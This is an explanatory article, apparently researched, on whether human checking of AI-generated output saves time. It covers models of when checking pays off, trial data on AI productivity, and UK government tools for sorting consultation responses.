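# Whether Human Review of AI Output Saves Effort in Practice

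## What checking AI output involves and how the effort is counted

In human review of AI output, a person, the reviewer, checks, corrects or approves what an AI system has produced before it is used. The output may be a draft report, a translation, a batch of documents sorted into categories or a change to a computer program. Organisations often call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. They adopt it because AI systems make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result.

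A model can write a page in seconds, but a person may then need half an hour to find out whether the page is right. Whether having a model write and a person check saves work depends on which minutes one counts and whose they are.

### The steps that cost a person time

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) bases an argument about time saved on a small office task, writing a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings (the financial reports that listed companies submit to a regulator). For a later experiment, Lijo fixes the brief's contents at nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each company in a single quarter. The unaided time is how long an analyst working without AI takes to open the filings, find the lines, work out the margins and write the page.

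An analyst using AI first writes instructions that specify the companies, quarter, measures and layout. The analyst then waits for the output, and the wait counts as working time unless the analyst has something else to do.

Reading the draft takes a few minutes and will catch a sentence that contradicts its neighbour or a margin of 400%, but not a plausible number from the wrong column. Quarterly filings often print the three-month figure beside the year-to-date figure, and a draft with the wrong one looks ordinary. Lijo planted that error in test briefs, along with figures from an earlier period or another company, transposed digits and margins with the wrong numerator.

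Comparing the draft with its sources is slower. For each figure, the analyst has to find the right filing, row and column, and for a margin also do a division. Citations help if the cited passages exist. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on document work from financial services. On real public filings, about 7 or 8% of the passages the tools cited did not appear in the filing.

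When a figure is wrong, the analyst corrects it and rechecks any sentence that relied on it. Signing off then takes a moment, but it makes the other steps necessary. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one participant described going through AI results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it".

All these minutes together (instructing, waiting, checking, repairing) make up the assisted time. Checking time is the part that goes on reading the output and comparing it with its sources or requirements. An error still in the brief when the analyst hands it over is an escaped error. The quantity of interest is then:

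net time saved = unaided time − assisted time − later cost of any extra escaped errors

The last term counts only "extra" errors, meaning those beyond what unaided work would have let through, because people make mistakes without AI too. In a consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo re-analyses, consultants working without AI got the answer wrong 15.5% of the time. If the AI workflow lets through fewer errors than unaided work, the last term becomes a gain.

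### Two analysts and one clock

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model for the same brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving both errors in. The numbers are invented to distinguish two ways of counting effort.

Measured by completion time, the careful analyst has saved 56 minutes and the hasty one 84. Timing stops when the analyst hands over the brief, so it includes the careful analyst's extra 28 minutes but not any later harm from the two wrong figures. A manager who looks only at completion times will therefore mistake the least careful reviewers for the most productive.

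Lijo instead proposes following both workflows until someone uses the output. On that view, the 28 minutes the hasty analyst saved are a loan, because two wrong figures still have to be corrected. *AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint, also treats unchecked output as a loan and adds that someone other than the borrower often has to repay it.

Suppose the brief would have contained no errors if written by hand. The careful analyst then saves a net 56 minutes. The hasty analyst saves 84 minutes, less the time later spent finding and undoing two errors. The hasty analyst saves more than the careful one only if each error takes less than 14 minutes, and saves nothing if each takes 42. A wrong revenue figure could use up 42 minutes in phone calls alone if it reaches a client, but it takes no time if nobody opens the brief again.

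### Four forms of review

An approval on file looks the same whatever the reviewer did beforehand, and people use the word "review" for at least four different activities.

The most demanding way to check is to read every item and compare it with its source. A reviewer who does this for all nine figures can in principle catch any wrong one. An omission, such as a one-off charge that the brief should have mentioned, is harder to catch because the reviewer would have to read the filings for more than those figures. People who look at everything still miss things. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people, some alone and some with an AI assistant, judged AI answers for which the researchers knew the right verdict. Those working alone were right 62.5% of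 the time, but they caught only 36.7% of the cases that the AI assistant got wrong, which were presumably harder.

Reading only a sample takes less effort. If one of the nine figures is wrong, a reviewer who checks three at random has a one-in-three chance of finding it, so sampling protects any particular brief poorly. Sampling is more useful over many briefs because it provides an estimate of how often the AI errs, though errors in the unread drafts remain uncorrected. By the formula that Lijo uses, if 100 audited drafts contain no failures, a reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of drafts are defective.

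A reviewer can do better than chance by choosing where to look. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the result is not direct evidence about human reviewers. Each draft contained one planted error, and the reviewer had a fixed number of lookups in the filings. On 25 drafts at each level, the reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single random lookup would have checked the faulty line about 15% of the time. The reviewer most often caught figures belonging to another company, which appear as duplicates on the page.

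Ahuja examines a more systematic way of choosing, in which the tool gives a confidence level for each item and the reviewer reads those with the lowest confidence first. Without confidence levels, the reviewer would have no basis for skipping anything and would have to read 100% of the items. When the tool gave both sources and confidence levels, that share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors affected at most 1% of items in 17 of 20 test set-ups. Ahuja calculated these shares from scored output, without human reviewers. On summaries of real filings, which are close to the analyst's brief, the confidence levels scored 0.52 for predicting correctness, where 0.5 is chance.

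A reviewer can also judge a group or a summary as a whole, without checking each item behind it. When an AI has sorted 400 customer complaints under twelve headings, a reviewer can check whether the headings make sense without opening the complaints. That will expose an absurd heading or a count that is wildly out of proportion, but not a complaint under the wrong heading. *GAZE* (2025) describes a related arrangement for video, in which software flags passages that may contain private data, for example, and the reviewer checks those passages instead of watching the whole recording. The reviewer will see the false alarms but may never see a passage that the software failed to flag. The six-minute analyst did something similar by reading the brief and judging it as a whole.

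People commonly approve AI output without reading it, which catches no errors. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure doesn't show how often each of them does so. They also cite Deloitte Australia, which apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain multiple AI-generated errors. Skipping the check can still be reasonable when errors are so rare and minor that looking for them takes more effort than it saves.

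### Why checking differs from producing

Someone who writes the brief by hand knows it is finished when all nine figures are on the page, each taken from a filing the writer had open. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Karen Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out that a reviewer has to decide what to check and how without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it might take. Feigh calls the resulting effort the "verification burden". Unlike the writer, the reviewer also has no clear point at which to stop, because six correct figures don't guarantee that the seventh is correct.

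When reviewers find an error, they have to correct it and recheck the output. Checking can feel like wasted effort when it turns up no errors, and Feigh notes that people gradually become less vigilant when automation usually performs well. Smooth prose makes this worse because people tend to believe what is easy to read, and an AI writes its good and bad passages in the same confident tone.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about AI in scientific research, argues that the time needed for checking depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, how expert the reviewer is and how much is at stake. A manager therefore can't estimate that time by counting pages. Reviewers spend much of it even when the output turns out to be sound.

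Feigh sees an older problem behind this burden, in which a person tries to regain authority over work they have partly delegated to a machine but are still responsible for. The engineer David Woods described the problem in 1985 in *Cognitive Technologies*, writing about expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis or other solution for a user to accept or override. He accepted that users have the authority to override the machine in principle, but doubted that they have much in practice. Users who can only accept or reject a solution may fall into the habit of rejecting everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable, or of leaving the decision to the machine because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious for them.

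One alternative is to solve the problem independently and compare answers. For the brief, that takes 90 minutes plus the time to compare, which is more than the unaided time. Woods also quotes a description of an integrated-circuit designer whose layout program leaves five wires unconnected. The designer doesn't know why the program placed things as it did, so they have to rethink the whole layout to finish it.

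Woods was arguing from a hypothetical system, and conceded that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. How far the argument applies to present-day AI depends on the output being checked. The brief is easy to check because the analyst can compare each figure with the filings and overrule the draft with confidence, though this takes some minutes. A recommendation about which of the three companies to buy is much harder to check, because the filings don't contain the answer and the reviewer must either reason it through from the start or defer. Ahuja concludes that a tool can be worthwhile even at full review if checking takes much less effort than producing, as in copying fields out of a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Feigh says that existing studies do not establish a universal verification "tax".

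### Kinds of evidence about effort

Researchers have measured all this in ways that are hard to combine. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Even for task completion time, some researchers used a clock and others used agreement scales or interviews, so the reviewers could usually compare the direction of results but not their size.

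A randomised trial comes closest to measuring the difference between unaided and assisted time, because chance decides which tasks get AI. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers did 246 real tasks, reported their hours, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't describe current ones, but the design is still instructive. It measures only an average effect, and from the same data Lijo could establish only that AI had helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. A trial also misses errors left in the finished work unless someone audits that work from both groups.

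Measuring how people divide their time requires a record of their work. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, with separate labels for writing code, prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Automatic activity logs are much easier to collect but less precise. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity, which doesn't capture time spent reading carefully without typing.

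The review system in *GAZE* records the time of every reviewer action, so its operators can work out the time per item and how often reviewers overrule the software. These times are best read as upper limits on the time spent reviewing, because a page may stay open for two minutes without anyone reading it. Very short times are still useful for spotting skipped reviews, since nobody read a long page that was open for two seconds. The system also sends a fixed share of accepted items to a blind second review, which provides information about errors that timestamps don't.

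Surveys record what people believe about their own effort, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. The developers in Becker's trial wrongly thought afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Wittig and colleagues also found that perceived effects across their field were more positive than objectively measured ones. Survey figures on hours lost to checking, such as the one in Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, therefore deserve caution.

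Eye tracking measures reading more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The researchers measured fixations, where the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations, which get shorter when someone reads closely. The label increased total fixation time by up to 60%, or 15 seconds on one 25-line passage. Saccade length did not change, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers had put faults in the code but did not score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped participants find any.

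## When checking cancels the time saved

### A ceiling on the speedup

A better AI leaves fewer mistakes to repair, but someone still has to write the instructions, wait for the output and check it. Call these times P, L and V, and the unaided time H. The assisted time can't be shorter than P + L + V, so:

speedup = H / assisted time ≤ H / (P + L + V)

Suppose an analyst needs 120 minutes to write a report by hand. With AI, the analyst spends 10 minutes on instructions, 5 waiting and 25 checking, for a total of 40. That is three times as fast if the drafts need no repairs, and 2.5 times as fast if repairs add 8 minutes on average. Without repairs, an AI that answered instantly would increase the speedup only to 3.4 times, whereas cutting the check to 10 minutes would increase it to 4.8. If the check took 105 minutes, the analyst would save no time even without repairs.

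Lijo states this ceiling, puts it at about 3.6 for GPT-5 on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing. Under that law, the part of a job that extra processors can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can run.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same idea to the size of a task. It divides a task into many small decisions, some of which the AI can't guess from what it already knows, and assumes that instructing, checking and correcting take a fixed average amount of human time per decision. In the simulations, a more capable AI cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. The simulations only work out the consequences of the assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence. Automated tests could remove much of the checking, but a person would still have to specify whatever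 the AI can't guess. Liang thinks the most likely way around this is an AI that learns what the person wants during the task.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly claims that, across the economy, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. But the time people should spend checking also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and a sufficiently reliable AI may need no checking.

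### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo offers a mathematical model of that choice. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it, and each further minute is as likely to reveal it as the last. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then:

1 − e^(−V/k)

With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

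An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, so finding it saves c − R minutes. At the start, a minute of checking has a chance of about q/k of finding an error, because there must be one to find (probability q) and this minute must reveal it (about 1/k). The minute therefore saves q(c − R)/k minutes on average. That is more than the minute it takes if:

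q > k / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves.

Above the threshold, the reviewer has to decide when to stop. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error has fallen from q to q × e^(−V/k). Another minute stops being worthwhile once that chance is down to the threshold, which gives:

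best checking time = k × ln(q / threshold)

At an error rate of 10%, this is 5 × ln(11.8), or 12.3 minutes. At 1%, it is 5 × ln(1.18), or about 50 seconds. The table applies the same formulas to four error rates. The last two columns give average minutes per draft, including time lost later to escaped errors.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Escaped errors | Total cost with best checking | Total cost with no checking |
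|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 25.8 min | 180 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer saves 17 minutes of checking, but the finished work contains just as many errors (third column). The reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk, and a better AI only gets the draft there sooner. Accuracy improves only when the AI's error rate drops below the threshold, where nobody checks the draft and all of its errors stay in the finished work.

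This added time can cancel the saving on a short task. Suppose a task takes 25 minutes by hand, without errors, and that instructing the AI and waiting for its output take 10 minutes. At an error rate of 10%, the AI workflow takes 28.3 minutes on average, about 3 minutes longer than working by hand. At an error rate of 1%, it saves 9 minutes. If the task took 90 minutes by hand and the other figures stayed the same, the AI workflow would save an hour even at a 10% error rate.

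An organisation that wants fewer errors as well as faster work can make the output easier to check, for instance by having the AI link each figure to its source. If that halves k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.42%, and reviewers miss half as many errors. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time also falls, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 50 seconds to about two minutes, because checks that used to take more time than they saved are now worth making.

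### Where the model fails

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs succeed and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, sets a checking time in advance and sticks to it, and takes full account of later consequences, whoever bears them.

Some of these assumptions matter little. If reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, the escaped error rate is no longer constant, but it rises only slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

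How the search proceeds matters more. When Lijo tried searches in which errors became easier or harder to find as the reviewer went on, the logarithmic rule failed, and the escaped error rate changed with the AI's error rate. Escaped errors can also fall to zero when a reviewer can complete the search, for example by checking all nine figures in the brief.

The model also assumes that k stays the same however rare errors are, but people don't seem to search that way. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues on similar grounds that checking very accurate output can take more effort than checking less accurate output. In Lijo's example, suppose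 k doubles to 10 minutes as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The threshold rises to 1.7%, which is above the AI's error rate, so the reviewer should stop checking. Then 1% of drafts go out with an error, up from 0.85% when the AI was less accurate and its drafts were checked.

Lijo's reviewer checks once, when the draft is finished. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares this with checking at intermediate points, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps such as online shopping and image editing. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, because people spent more time confirming steps but less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks lengthened the task by 4.5%.

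Nobody has tested Lijo's model on people. Lijo tested two of its predictions on AI reviewers, but not the prediction that a better AI leaves the escaped error rate unchanged. The formulas are best read as a way to calculate what checking is worth under stated assumptions, not as a description of what reviewers do.

### When someone else pays for the error

In an office, the assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewer counts all the time an escaped error will take later. If an escaped error takes 600 minutes, but only 60 of them fall on the reviewer, the reviewer's own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, it makes sense for the reviewer not to check. The organisation and the reviewer together then lose 60 minutes per draft instead of 18.3.

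*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds its model around this conflict. A worker can do the task alone, give it to the AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and check. A tiny change in the worker's ability or in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between these options, whereas Lijo's checking time shrinks smoothly to zero.

They also disagree with Lijo about how a better AI affects quality. In their illustrative figures, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A worker who is quick by hand but can't spot the AI's errors spends 1 unit of effort on the task, and success is worth 14 units more than failure. Handing the task to the AI would save 1 unit of effort but lose 1.4 units through extra failures, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, handing the task over loses only 0.7 units, so the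 worker switches to the AI and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%.

Lijo's model leaves out this switch because its reviewer always uses AI. The harm also requires a conflict of interest between the worker and the organisation. Huang and colleagues show that if both put the same value on success, failure and effort, access to AI can't leave the organisation worse off than having no AI.

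The paper uses 38 cases diagnosed by one clinician to illustrate how to fit its model, and says that this doesn't validate the model. With AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, and matched the experts on every finding in 15 cases (39.5%) instead of 17 (44.7%).

Paying reviewers for accurate work becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a reward for each correct item, and a check takes 5 minutes and always finds any error. The check changes the outcome only when the AI was wrong. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the reward has to be worth 50 minutes' wages to make checking worthwhile, and if it errs 1% of the time, 500 minutes' wages. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors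 become rarer. They extend a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes for managers.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is worth 100 minutes' wages, checking earns the reviewer 5 minutes' wages per item on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes on its own. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted ones.

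Researchers also disagree about what people do with the time they save. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers spend it on more projects. A better AI then raises total output if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI ability, a better AI lowers total output. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's earlier *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion even when people don't misjudge the AI, because a better AI gives them less reason to stay attentive.

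### Break-even error cost

All these calculations need a figure for the later cost of an error, and few organisations have one. Lijo suggests turning the question round and asking how costly an error would have to be for the AI workflow to stop paying. That is the break-even error cost:

break-even error cost = time saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, an organisation saves time overall only if it can undo an error in less than 600 minutes (18/0.03). When AI instead makes the work slower but more accurate, errors must take longer than the break-even time to undo. For example, if AI adds 6 minutes per task and prevents two errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error would have taken more than 300 minutes to undo (6/0.02).

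Researchers have to measure both time and errors, with and without AI, to calculate the figure. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured both for management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the results are for a model that is long out of date.

In one part of the experiment, 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how the data should be interpreted, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work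 without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 47 min |

Consultants who took the course saved 11.5 minutes and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives the break-even that Lijo reports, 47 minutes per wrong answer. The course increased both the time saved and the errors, so the break-even hardly changed. The 47-minute estimate is rough because the group had only 125 people. Sampling error in the wrong answers alone could put it anywhere from about 33 to 82 minutes.

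Forty-seven minutes is slightly longer than the whole task took by hand, so using GPT-4 would still have saved a little time if a colleague had noticed the mistake at once and redone the analysis, but not if the client had begun investing in the wrong brand. The mistake may also have been harder to notice. Graders who hadn't been told the right answer gave the course group's recommendations an average of 7.3 out of 10 for coherence, against 5.9 for the group without AI. AI users scored higher even among consultants whose answers were wrong.

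These figures don't estimate the usual effect of AI, even in 2023, because the researchers revised the case until GPT-4 failed at it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave other consultants 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and those who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. When speed and quality both improve, there is no break-even point to calculate, because there are no extra errors to weigh against the time saved.

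### What it takes to stop checking

If the AI errs less often than the threshold, the organisation can save the checking time altogether. But it doesn't know the error rate until it has audited some drafts, and a handful of clean ones proves little. If the true rate is q, the chance that n drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, the organisation needs enough clean drafts to push that chance down to 5%, which works out at:

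number of clean audits ≈ 3 / q

For Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, the exact number is 352 clean audits, which take 88 hours at 15 minutes each. A firm that already checks every draft can count its past checks if they were thorough, because a careless reviewer would record a draft with a missed error as clean. The number is much lower when uncaught errors waste less time. If each one wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold is 10% and about 30 clean audits are enough.

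An AI that is good enough will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.42%, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The organisation can decide in advance to allow one error, but then it needs about 560 audits. The result holds only for the kind of task audited and the version of the AI that produced the drafts, so the organisation has to start counting again if it changes either.

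## Whether reviewers still read everything when AI groups the material

Before the British government changes a policy, it often holds a public consultation, in which anyone can answer a set of questions in their own words. Officials then work out which points people raised and how often. According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), when officials do this by hand, a team reads some of the responses to list the themes, then reads all of them to record which themes each response mentions.

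AI tools can now do most of that sorting, so a reviewer can check the themes without reading the responses. These tools are the best-documented case of what reviewers do with grouped output, because the government has published review times and correction counts for them.

### How the tools work

The Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the UK government, developed a tool called Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, built a similar one called the Consultation Analysis Tool. In both tools, the AI first proposes a list of themes based on all the responses to a question. Officials then merge, split, reword, add or remove themes. Once they approve the list, the AI assigns each response to the themes it mentions. Reviewers can then check these assignments against the responses and correct them.

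Approving the AI's list of themes means judging perhaps ten or twenty per question, whereas checking which responses it put under each theme can mean opening tens of thousands. But approval still isn't quick. When the Scottish Government tried Consult, the developers first showed officials three example responses for each theme, then ten after the officials asked for more. The officials found the work mentally demanding, and each round of edits was as hard as the last. Afterwards they thought they should have changed the AI's list less. Makinson and colleagues didn't report how long this step took, and their published review times don't include it.

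### Reviewers who opened every response

The Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures drew about 2,000 responses to six questions. Six expert reviewers divided the answers between them. Each saw one answer at a time beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and could change the ticks. The median review took 23 seconds, and the reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases.

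The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a much larger test during its consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 answers, and one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738. The median review took 19 seconds. Reviewers left 73% of the answers checked by only one person exactly as Consult had sorted them.

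When reviewers made corrections, they mostly added themes. In the DWP's single review they added 19,047 and removed 6,498, and in Scotland they added 1,671 and removed 763. An official who opens a group and reads its contents can spot a response that doesn't belong there, but won't see one that the AI left out. About three quarters of the DWP corrections fixed omissions of this kind.

The reviewers in both tests opened every answer because the task required it. The Incubator ran the DWP exercise to help the department decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses once the consultation closed. The timings therefore measure how long item-by-item checking takes, but not whether officials would check every item in ordinary use. Scottish reviewers said they would prefer not to check every response, though they were uneasy about trusting the output without any human checks.

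### Whether the review times allow full reading

Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute, or four words a second. The table applies that speed to the DWP figures.

| Time spent on the answer | Average length | Time needed to read it | Average theme changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | 14 words | 3.5 seconds | 0.40 |
| 5–10 seconds | 21 words | 5.3 seconds | 0.39 |
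| 10–20 seconds | 33 words | 8.3 seconds | 0.53 |
| 20–30 seconds | 44 words | 11 seconds | 0.64 |
| 30–40 seconds | 52 words | 13 seconds | 0.69 |
| 40–60 seconds | 60 words | 15 seconds | 0.72 |
| Over 60 seconds | 70 words | 17.5 seconds | 0.72 |

The median of 19 seconds falls in the third row. A reviewer who reads a 33-word answer in about 8 seconds has 11 seconds left to compare it with the ticked themes, which seems enough for someone who already knows the list.

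Only the fastest reviews leave doubt about whether reviewers read the whole answer. At a normal reading speed, a reviewer who spent 5 seconds on a 14-word answer had 1.5 seconds left for the themes, and one who spent 2 seconds can't have finished reading. But DWP reviewers still changed 0.40 themes per answer in these reviews, so many of them were doing more than clicking through. In Scotland, the fastest reviewers changed only 0.07 themes per answer, but those answers averaged 12 words and may have been easy to sort.

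Reading the longer answers accounts for less than a third of the extra time in the slower reviews. Answers that took 40 to 60 seconds to review were on average 46 words longer than those that took under 5. The extra words take 11.5 seconds to read, but the reviews took at least 35 seconds longer. Reviewers presumably spent most of the difference deciding which themes applied, or doing something else. The software measured review time from when an answer first appeared on screen until the next one appeared, so the times include any interruptions.

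These figures can't prove that people read everything. An average of 14 words in the fastest group could include a 60-word answer that somebody passed in four seconds. A better test would divide the length of each answer by the time spent on it and count the speeds too fast for reading. The software recorded the time spent on each answer, but the Incubator published only averages.

### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses

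The Independent Water Commission, which the UK government set up to review the water industry in England and Wales, also used Consult. Ministers announced in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that the tool had sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts "only needed 22 hours to check the results".

The 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, enough to read six words. Checking every response at the DWP's median of 19 seconds would have taken about 264 hours, so the experts can't have read everything in 22 hours.

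The reviewers most likely checked a sample. The Independent Water Commission (2025) describes an evaluation that compared the tool's output with the work of human reviewers "across a sample of responses". Its account of the method gives no sample size, and neither the Commission nor the government breaks down the 22 hours. At 19 seconds each, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 reviews. The government also mentions two groups of experts. If both groups checked the same answers within those hours, they would have covered about 2,100 answers.

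Another difference is that the Commission's headline number, 50,114, counts submissions to a 73-question questionnaire, while the DWP's 87,738 counts answers to single questions. A submission with five written answers would take five reviews, so a full check could have needed far more than 264 hours. However, about 96% of the submissions came through campaigns, and some of these required little separate reading. One campaign sent 970 copies of a uniform template, which the Commission considered separately from the main analysis.

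For some submissions, the Commission didn't rely on grouping. Water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long documents that didn't follow the questionnaire, and policy experts analysed these individually. The government mentions this work in its announcement but doesn't say how many hours it took.

The announcement also gives accuracy figures. Consult agreed with one or both of the expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match. If agreement means choosing an identical set of themes, a third group of people that agreed with each expert group 55% of the time could have matched at least one of them up to 77.5% of the time. Most of the gap between 55% and 83% could therefore come from how the government counted agreement.

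The F1 score gives a fairer comparison. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a correct one. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

### Reading a sample at the Department for Transport

The Department for Transport chose from the start to have officials read only some of the responses. By the time of its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department had used the tool on about 200,000 answers from four live exercises, totalling more than 8 million words. Officials must read a random sample of answers while they review the list of themes, before the AI assigns answers to the approved themes. A formal check of those assignments is optional.

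The size of the sample depends on how likely it is to contain every main theme. Suppose a question has 15 themes, and each appears in 5% of the answers. A single theme is absent from a random sample of n answers with probability 0.95^n. If the themes occur independently, the chance that all 15 appear at least once is:

(1 − 0.95^n)^15

This reaches 95% at 111 answers. The department's own model, which it fitted to 200,000 simulated consultations, gives a recommended number of 120 for a similar case with 5,000 answers. If officials still find missing themes after that, they should keep reading until no new ones turn up.

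Such a sample can easily miss rarer themes. A theme that appears in 1% of answers has a 30% chance of being absent from a random sample of 120. In a consultation on driving-test bookings, with about 25,600 answers per question, 1% would be 256 people. The tool also produces a separate list of rare themes that may matter for policy, and officials review it. But a small sample gives them little chance of discovering a rare theme that the AI has missed.

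Officials reported that the theme review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers, or 96 seconds each, ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. This was much slower than in the Consult tests, but the officials were also revising the list and often wanted to discuss changes with a colleague. The department attributes much of the variation to the length of the answers and the number of themes. It didn't measure how length changed the way people read, or test the effects of time pressure or trust.

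The department made checking the tool's assignments optional because it judged them accurate enough, and it argued that officials' time was better spent on getting the themes right and interpreting the results. It advises officials to report broad proportions, such as "a dominant view", because the people who respond to a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public.

The department also relies on confidence intervals, which give a range for the estimated share of answers that mention each theme. To calculate them, the software draws 1,000 random samples from the answers the AI has sorted and recalculates the shares each time. This shows how much the result might vary with a different set of answers, but it doesn't account for sorting mistakes, because if the AI consistently misses a theme, every sample will contain the same mistake. The department tried to use the AI's own confidence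 to communicate uncertainty, but that confidence appeared very high even when reviewers thought the AI was wrong.

Officials usually read more answers later, when they choose quotations for the final report. They can then spot an answer under the wrong theme, but they have little reason to look for answers the AI left out of a theme, because the quotations are meant to illustrate it. The department required officials to read every response to consultations that received fewer than 50. A call for evidence on net zero ports had about 34 answers per question, averaging 260 words, and the team reviewed all the answers and the AI's theme assignments. Users still reported saving time on small consultations and liked the consistent structure.

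### Reviewers who had already seen the AI's answer

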